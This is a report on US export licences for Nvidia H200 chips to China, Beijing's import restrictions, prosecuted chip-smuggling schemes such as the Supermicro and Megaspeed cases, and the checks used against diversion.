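The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, which does not in itself bar exports to them. Chris McGuire, the former official who had criticised BIS over foreign subsidiaries, told Reuters that more than 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the list, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review (AsiaOne's *US signed off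 on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). The four companies' 272,000 chips are 31% of the total approved, but far fewer chips had arrived. Inquisitr reports that some approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, so the criticism is fairer for those already on it.

The Commerce Department replied that it was following the January policy, which adds security requirements that applicants must meet before the department will consider a case on its merits. Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

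### Licences for companies with empty offices

Some of the approved companies were much harder to identify than Tencent. One was New Matrix, which BIS had cleared to build H200s into AI servers. Reporters from The New York Times visited its registered address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found it empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) write in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish edition of their article, that the company was 17 months old and did not appear in the building's directory.

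Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises the rest of the investigation. Chinese corporate records link two of New Matrix's main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm that has been on the Entity List since 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper they thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with Wise Road. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. Other approved companies had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. BIS had cleared about two dozen companies to buy or handle H200s.

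None of this proves that New Matrix or Maginfra diverted any chips. A company can work somewhere other than its registered address, and a shared shareholder does not establish control. The licences may also have complied with the rules, because BIS has postponed extending the Entity List to companies owned by listed parties. But the policy relies on case-by-case review, and visiting the address and searching corporate records are among the simplest checks a reviewer can make. New Matrix also supplies servers, so BIS would need to know who its customers are as well as who owns it.

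BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. This shows that it is punishing some violations but does not explain how New Matrix passed the review. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology, and that China strictly limited H200 imports anyway.

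Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report from The Information, a technology publication. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said that in some cases he told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. The sources are anonymous, and their accounts do not include the names of the companies that benefited.

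Kessler had defended the department's approach before the same House committee in July. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the latest approvals at the time included a unit of ZTE, the telecoms company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to breaking US sanctions on Iran. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, accused President Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip and complained that BIS had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

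### Beijing's import approvals

Beijing required the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, to approve each H200 purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. For months the agency approved almost none. BIS had cleared about ten companies by May 2026, but none had received a chip.

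China's government wanted companies to buy Chinese processors, partly so that domestic chipmakers would have the revenue to improve them. It also had reason to be cautious about relying on American chips, since Washington had blocked H20 sales with a letter and then allowed them again as part of a trade deal. But Chinese AI companies were short of compute, and Chinese-made chips could not yet match the H200 for training.

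The Information reported in July that Chinese officials were moving towards a compromise. The officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should use Chinese processors first for inference (running finished models). AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) repeats that report's estimate that China could approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of what BIS had licensed.

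Beijing also tried to keep most of the chips off the mainland. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters summary of Financial Times reporting, says that regulators told companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong. BIS treats a delivery there as an export to China because Hong Kong is part of China, but the city has its own customs border, so for Beijing the chips have not yet entered the mainland market.

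Hong Kong does not have enough spare electricity for data centers on this scale. A server with eight H200s can draw about 10 kilowatts. The Financial Times put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips for each company, which would fill 12,500 servers and need about 125 megawatts before cooling. Several companies using their full allowances would need several times that. A company could therefore have an American licence, Beijing's permission to use Hong Kong, and the money to buy the chips, but still lack the electricity to run them there.

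### How many chips arrived

On 14 July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that his assessment covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. The first sizeable deliveries came a few weeks later. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported on 19 August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of the reported allowance. (The committee's later figure of 150,000 for Tencent includes its subsidiaries and may include AMD chips, so it does not necessarily contradict the allowance.)

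By early November, a source had told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. If "several" means three to six, the total is 30,000 to 60,000, or roughly 3% to 7% of the number BIS approved. Other sources said small quantities had also come in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

The same Reuters story reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. Two people familiar with the matter gave that figure. If they and Kessler were both right, nearly all of those chips arrived there in under four months.

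AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Before sales began, Reuters had reported a planned price of about $27,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost more than $16 billion. Nvidia therefore cannot have recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sold in that quarter. Nvidia may still have owned much of that stock, because Tom's Hardware reported in August that the company was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

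The 89,000 is also more than the 30,000 to 60,000 that reached the large internet companies. Part of the difference could be chips that went to smaller buyers, or that customers had paid for but left in Hong Kong. Tens of thousands of licensed H200s had probably entered the mainland by the autumn, but likely fewer than 100,000.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Its sales forecast for the quarter that includes December contained none. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Kress had replaced Jensen Huang, who resigned amid allegations of an affair with a suspected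 Chinese spy, and Congress was examining Nvidia's business in China. By then, a Chinese company could have permission from both governments and still find Nvidia unwilling to sell. AMD said only that it complied with export laws and gave no figures for its own deliveries.

Chinese companies can still buy chips that need no licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The sales are not complete, and Beijing could still interfere with them. But the orders are worth more than 14 times the licensed Hopper sales that Nvidia reported for its October quarter, so many buyers may now get most of their lawful computing power by buying weaker chips in large numbers.

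### Arguments over selling older chips

Huang argued for years that American companies should compete for the Chinese market. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it was "a disservice to our country". The argument is partly that revenue from China pays for research on the next generation of chips, and partly that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, and moving to another company's chips takes time and introduces errors. Chinese developers have less reason to move as long as they can buy Nvidia's older products. Huawei then loses sales and the complaints from large, demanding customers that would help it improve its chips. Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to keep its developers reliant on American technology while holding back the best products.

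Washington can threaten to cut off a country that depends on American chips. Beijing's behaviour gives this argument some support, since it has refused chips that its leading companies badly want, which suggests that it sees relying on them as a risk. A licence also names a buyer and attaches conditions to the sale, while a smuggled chip comes with neither.

Opponents reply that Chinese AI companies lack compute more than anything else. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in January that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". His committee voted 42–2 that month for a bill to require licences for certain chips by statute, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. CNAS estimated that Huawei would likely produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026,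 so the chips that BIS approved would have added more than twice as much compute as Huawei could. Washington cannot recover chips once they are delivered, even if it refuses later sales.

*Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that even small sales are a serious risk. DeepSeek's record gives this claim some support. The company became widely known abroad in January 2025 for R1, a model built on V3, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s. A delivery of 10,000 H200s contains almost five times as many chips, each with more memory and a faster interconnect. Leading models now need much more compute than V3 did, but 10,000 H200s are still enough for a lot of useful research.

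The two sides disagree mainly about whether an imported H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to the supply. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, imports do not reduce its sales, and China ends up with more compute. Beijing's policy makes this outcome more likely because it reserves the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and steers inference towards domestic suppliers. The argument from dependence would be stronger if Beijing let companies buy as many H200s as they liked, but far more American compute would then reach China.

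## How chips are smuggled into China

The H200 is close to the best chip that BIS will normally consider licensing for China, and Beijing has let few of them in. A Chinese company that wants more H200s, or Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips, may be able to buy ones smuggled in without the required US licence.

Most public knowledge of this trade comes from criminal cases and from reporters who have talked to the sellers, and the strength of the evidence varies widely. An American indictment is an accusation that a grand jury has approved after hearing only the prosecutors' side. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, but it does not settle the case against anyone else. By December 2026 several defendants had pleaded guilty, but the claims about the largest quantities of smuggled chips were still mainly allegations.

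### The common pattern

Most cases follow a similar pattern. A company that looks like an ordinary customer orders servers and names a destination the seller can ship to without a licence. It may call itself a cloud provider, and some of these companies do own data centers. The servers leave for the declared country, though they may not reach it. Another company, often a trader or a freight handler, then takes them over and sends them to China, where a broker sells them or delivers them to a customer who ordered them in advance.

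Before the November 2026 rule, most sales to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence in practice, so BIS saw few of them in advance. The seller had to judge the buyer, largely from documents the buyer supplied. Manufacturers and BIS can inspect the servers later, but smugglers have sometimes deceived the inspectors.

Epoch AI found that the chips had passed through middlemen in all the diversion cases known by April 2026. This probably suits the final buyer, because a large Chinese AI company that smuggled chips itself would risk being put on the Entity List, whereas a small trading company can close and its owner can open another.

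Selling the chips inside China is legal under Chinese law. US law still requires a licence for the resale, but American officials cannot arrest a broker in Shenzhen, and Chinese police have no reason to. Most of the people who risk prison work outside China or travel abroad.

### The Supermicro case

The largest indictment concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a server maker in San Jose, California. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send its servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the allegations without naming the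 manufacturer, which the Associated Press (AP) has identified as Supermicro.

According to the prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which court papers call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes to ship to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records to convince Supermicro that Company-1 was keeping the servers.

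China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, the month BIS announced tighter chip thresholds. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025.

That $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 bought, some of which may never have reached China. The most specific allegation is that the group diverted at least $510 million worth to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors also say that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore estimates that the diverted servers were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

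Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. That is roughly $31,000 per chip, so $510 million would have bought about 16,000, or somewhat fewer if the spring shipments contained a larger share of B200s, which are more expensive. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 licensed H200s by August 2026, seven months after BIS opened the way for such sales. If the allegation is true, one group of smugglers delivered more chips in about three weeks than either company had received under license in those seven months.

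Supermicro's compliance staff checked whether Company-1 still had the servers. Prosecutors say that the real ones had already gone to China and that the defendants had set out thousands of non-working replicas in their place. The compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department sent its own inspectors. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and others changing serial-number stickers on 18 December 2025, the day before that inspection. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

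The compliance team was in a weak position because, if the charges are true, two of the people deceiving it were senior managers at its own company who would have known which records it wanted to see. BIS also had suspicions, and Epoch AI notes that the agency put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public.

*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports from the court docket that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. He admitted conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give information and testify if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court plans to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

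Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling and fraud charges carry up to five years each. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors call him a fugitive. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said in March that the men's conduct broke its policies. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has left the board and that Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Sun's guilty plea makes it hard to dispute that somebody diverted servers, but prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw knew and did.

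### Smaller cases

Prosecutors in the United States and Asia have brought other cases over smaller quantities. In the table below, the chip counts for Houston, Tampa, ALX Solutions and Singapore come from Epoch AI, which drew on court papers and news reports. The EarthMade figure comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Keelung figures come from a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*.

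| Case | Quantity | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|
| Houston (Hao Global) | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | 400 A100s | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Los Angeles (ALX Solutions) | About 1,600 H100s | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Los Angeles (EarthMade Computer) | Servers worth more than $300 million | Owner charged, September 2026 |
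| Singapore | About 15,600 H100s | Three people charged with fraud, February 2025 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China | Nine people charged, August 2026 |

In the Houston case, some of the smuggling began inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, admitted to smuggling and unlawful exports. Prosecutors said that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, about three times as many as investigators believe reached China. Others charged in the investigation allegedly told sellers that some of the chips were for American customers. A sale within the United States normally needs no export licence, so the seller has less reason to ask questions. Workers at a US warehouse then allegedly replaced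 Nvidia's markings with labels for a made-up brand, SANDKYAN, according to EconoTimes.

The declared buyer in the Tampa case was Janford Realtor, nominally an estate agency. Prosecutors say it never completed a property deal. A supplier would have had good reason to ask why an estate agency needed data-center chips, but one of the defendants allegedly supplied the chips through his own electronics company. Prosecutors say the group completed two shipments of A100s and that law enforcement stopped two later shipments of H100s and H200s.

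According to prosecutors, ALX Solutions opened soon after the October 2022 controls and declared shipments to Singapore and Malaysia. Payments came from Hong Kong and mainland China rather than from the supposed recipients. A bank might have noticed this mismatch, but a customs officer who saw only the shipping papers would not have.

The other Los Angeles defendant is Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally move servers for other people, so payments of that size were a warning sign. In one transaction, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged accomplice later told an official in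 Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If the other servers in the alleged $300 million scheme cost about the same, there would have been more than 1,000 in total.

An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, a more serious accusation than selling to a private company. Lui faces charges of conspiring to break export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, so by the time of any conviction, Chinese users will have had the chips for years.

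EconoTimes notes that in one Los Angeles prosecution the paperwork looked valid when the goods left, because exports to the declared destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, did not then need licences. Under the November 2026 rule, most sellers now need one.

Some prosecutions concern chips that the defendants may never have obtained. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the case of Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and planned to send them to China through Thailand. A conspiracy charge can cover an unsuccessful plan, so the value of the chips in an indictment can be much higher than the value of those that reached China.

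EconoTimes reviewed five American prosecutions of 14 defendants in total. The cases had produced guilty pleas and judgments, but in one of them the court had excluded key evidence. EconoTimes does not name that case, so it is hard to tell how much the ruling weakened the prosecution. Prosecutors may depend heavily on such evidence, because false paperwork can make an illegal sale look ordinary unless they can show what the defendants knew.

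The Keelung case in Taiwan also involves people who worked for the suppliers. The nine defendants include a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees in Taiwan. Prosecutors allege that the group got approval to buy 130 servers through a company called Flying Tiger Technology. The group then allegedly forged documents to persuade Nvidia and Supermicro that the servers would stay in a Taiwanese data center. Instead, 74 went to customers in China by way of Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. With eight chips in each server, that is 592 chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100.

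Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped the other 56 servers, 43% of the total. That figure is weak evidence of how well customs checks work in general, because shipments that nobody notices rarely lead to an indictment.

The main charges in Keelung are breach of trust and forgery, which are crimes under Taiwanese law regardless of American export rules. Three of the defendants also face securities charges for allegedly stripping assets from a Taiwanese company, and the authorities are looking for the head of another business (三立新聞網, *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人*, 2026). Prosecutors put the illegal profit at about $21.2 million and have asked for sentences of up to six years (葉, *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年*, 2026). Supermicro has dismissed the employees involved and says it is cooperating.

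Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Deceiving a supplier can be a crime under Singapore's own law.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose case probably influenced the November 2026 rule, bought far more chips than any company in the smaller cases. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips. The servers and racks Nvidia could find at Megaspeed's sites were equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI, which takes these numbers from press investigations, values the missing 50,000 at about $1.7 billion and assumes most were Blackwell chips.

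The missing chips may not have been smuggled. Megaspeed could have had servers in storage or in transit when Nvidia counted, or sold some to customers who needed no licence. Epoch AI allows for this by including zero in its range for the number diverted to China. But 50,000 chips would fill more than 6,000 eight-chip servers, and a company that had handled that many lawfully should be able to show where they went.

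In late November 2026, Bloomberg found Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Unless these were weaker models that need no licence, somebody almost certainly broke US export rules to get them there. Their presence there does not prove that they came from Megaspeed.

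On 8 December prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a new indictment that replaces the one from March and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, helped arrange the servers' shipment to China and used companies he controlled to hide who was buying. Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that the customers allegedly included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. The three conspiracy charges against Shao carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison.

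Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes more of the alleged evidence. Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's checks. To get around this, Liaw allegedly had Sun place Shao's order for more than 1,000 servers through a company in Japan. In a text message, Liaw allegedly named Megaspeed as the real buyer. If the allegations are true, Supermicro's compliance staff correctly identified a risky customer, but Liaw, one of the company's most senior executives, helped that customer buy under another name.

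Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. Prosecutors say Liaw was still pursuing business with Shao a month later, urging him to order 256 servers quickly. In October 2025, the New York Times published an article about Alice Huang, headlined with the question of whether China was buying banned chips. Liaw at some point sent Shao a screenshot of it, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji. This exchange is weak evidence by itself, since an innocent supplier might also worry about such a story. The earlier text about the real buyer would be much harder for the defence to explain.

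If each server held eight chips, the order for more than 1,000 servers would have contained over 8,000 chips. The order probably does not explain the 50,000 missing chips, because servers ordered by a Japanese company would not normally appear in Megaspeed's own import records. In April, Epoch AI noted reports that Megaspeed's suppliers were Nvidia and the server maker Aivres, and thought that Megaspeed and Company-1 were different companies. If prosecutors prove their case, the servers Shao arranged may therefore need to be added to any that Megaspeed diverted from its own imports.

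Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. Prosecutors call Shao a fugitive. AP reported that he is probably in China and said it could not tell whether he had a lawyer. The indictment does not accuse Alice Huang, although AP thought an unnamed "Owner-1" in it matched her description.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with Alice Huang, and the board has since reinstated him. In a written statement to Congress on 1 December, he said that "to the best of my knowledge" Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was doing so. He promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law.

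Jensen Huang's denial is about what he and Nvidia knew, so it could be true even if Megaspeed diverted chips. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed suggests that it had some concern about the company by mid-2025, although a seller can reasonably drop a customer without proof of lawbreaking.

### The resale market in China

Sellers of restricted chips can advertise in China without fear of the local police, so reporters have found many of them. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security thought that smuggling was still fairly limited but expected larger operations to follow. Epoch AI's review of later press investigations suggests that larger operations did follow.

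In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering the chips on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. Many said they had dozens of chips each month. The New York Times reported in August that nearly 100 shops claimed to sell the chips, and its reporter spoke to 11. One vendor said companies bought 200 or 300 from him at a time, and another described an order for 2,000, enough to fill 250 servers.

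A seller may exaggerate its stock, and several sellers may offer the same chips to a reporter. Reporters have also seen sales contracts and photographs of restricted chips in China, which are better evidence that real deals took place. This evidence is not enough to estimate the size of the whole market, because some of the largest deals may never be advertised publicly.

The sellers and couriers in Epoch AI's list operated on very different scales. One college student moved six A100s, equal in speed to about two H100s. A merchant in Shenzhen handled 60. A seller called Leslie Zhou handled about 2,000 chips, and a broker who went by Mike handled 4,800.

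Another broker, who called himself William, arranged an order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough that Nvidia required an on-site inspection to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted. An order this large from an appliance maker suggests that demand for smuggled chips extended well beyond China's leading AI companies.

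The market grew after the US government cut off H20 sales to China in April 2025. More than $1 billion worth of restricted AI chips entered China between then and July, according to the Financial Times. One distributor, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million worth. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, with the combined processing speed of 44,000 H100s.

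Some companies that had relied on the H20 probably turned to smugglers to replace it. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after product and was widely available in China, although Nvidia had never been allowed to sell it there. The B200's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15 times the H20's.

The $1 billion figure and the $510 million in the Supermicro case should not be added together, because they cover some of the same weeks and may count some of the same servers. Supermicro's servers were popular with the resellers the Financial Times described, including Gate of the Era. Those resellers also offered Dell and Asus servers, and the newspaper did not establish each brand's share of the trade.

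Demand for smuggled chips seemed to weaken in July, when the US government said it would allow H20 sales again. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Epoch AI found no clear evidence on whether those companies went back to buying smuggled chips.

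## How sellers and governments try to stop smuggling

Several parties can notice that a server is on its way to China. The seller checks the customer, BIS may review a licence application, customs officers handle the shipment, and inspectors may visit the data center afterwards. Each sees only part of the deal, and some lose money if they check carefully.

### Customer screening

The company that takes the order makes the first check. It collects the buyer's registration papers, the names of its owners and the address where the servers will run, and compares the names with US lists of restricted parties. BIS publishes "red flags", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's business. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a seller who notices a red flag must ask questions. The seller may not "self-blind", for example by telling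 sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the chips.

A thorough check takes staff time and may lose the seller the order, while its main benefit is a lower risk of punishment years later. The companies with the most to lose are also far from the final customer. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, sell Nvidia-based servers to many more small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert the chips. The reseller is also liable under US law, but it may have few assets and no US office.

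For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald want sellers to use software that traces ownership through corporate filings. It could reveal, for instance, that a new cloud company has the same director as a company on the Entity List. The software would miss any link that isn't in a filing, and it would not have helped in the Supermicro case if, as prosecutors allege, a senior executive was helping the customer hide.

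In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that Congress should require stricter customer checks on sales inside the United States too, to make the chips harder for smugglers to get.

### What Nvidia says it knew

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). He explained that computer makers, rather than Nvidia, supply the finished systems to data centers and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026).

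In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". After the Supermicro indictment, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether such remarks had misled the officials who grant Nvidia's licences (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). When Warren raised the denials at the hearing, Huang replied, "It was not a lie," and said he believed that one customer, Megaspeed, had not diverted chips. His 2025 denial had covered all customers, and by that year newspapers had already interviewed dozens of people in China who were selling restricted chips.

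Nvidia's legal liability for diversion by a customer depends largely on what Nvidia knew. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company. If the letters contain warnings about Megaspeed from when Nvidia was still supplying it, Nvidia will find it harder to argue that it did not know.

### End-user statements

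The seller may also ask the buyer to sign a statement of who will use the servers, where, and for what. A smuggler loses nothing by signing a false one, and the seller has little incentive to question a statement that allows a profitable sale. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the declared use with business registers and annual reports. This check would have cast doubt on the estate agency in the Tampa case, but not on a front company that owns a data center. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low.

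A false statement still helps prosecutors. Without one, prosecutors in the Singapore fraud case might have had no offence to charge under local law.

### Licence review

If the sale needs a licence, BIS reviews the application, usually together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Officials can consult intelligence reports and other companies' applications, which a seller cannot see. They can also ask American embassy staff to visit the buyer before deciding. But each visit delays a sale, and sellers and foreign governments press for quick answers.

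Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that officials had "rubber-stamped" licences before the Trump administration (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Reporters later found empty offices at two companies approved under Kessler, which suggests that reviews are still weak.

Smugglers have mostly avoided this check by declaring a destination that needed no licence. The November 2026 rule makes that harder in five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS has not published its evidence against each country, or shown how much more the new rule will achieve than better enforcement of the existing rules.

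### Customs

Before goods leave the United States, the exporter files an electronic declaration naming the parties, the value and the destination. Customs officers and BIS can search these filings. But if the declared buyer and destination look lawful, an officer has little reason to open the boxes, and a port that holds up lawful cargo loses business. Servers that go from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia don't pass through American customs.

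Foreign customs services enforce their own countries' laws. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin, so its customs officers now have a domestic law to enforce. Smugglers can still describe servers containing these chips as ordinary computers.

Auditors could later trace a random sample of chips through invoices, bills of lading and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald think this would work mainly against unsophisticated smugglers, because sophisticated ones can forge the documents.

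### Inspection after delivery

Nvidia and the server makers inspect some customers' sites. They can enter only if the customer agrees, and their main sanction is to stop selling to that customer. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia dropped Megaspeed as a customer in June 2025 after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed's staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". A seller that finds a problem loses a customer and may create evidence that it should have asked questions earlier.

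The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out end-use checks, which its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls a critical element of its work. BIS inspectors have little to gain from overlooking missing chips, but they often lack a list of which chips should be at a site. BIS's records cover what sellers shipped over time, and most buyers don't have to keep a current inventory for it.

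The dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest that inspectors need to do more than count boxes and read serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that they also check the identity of the staff who show them round, look for altered labels and make sure the machines work. A switched-on chip can also be identified by a secret cryptographic key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

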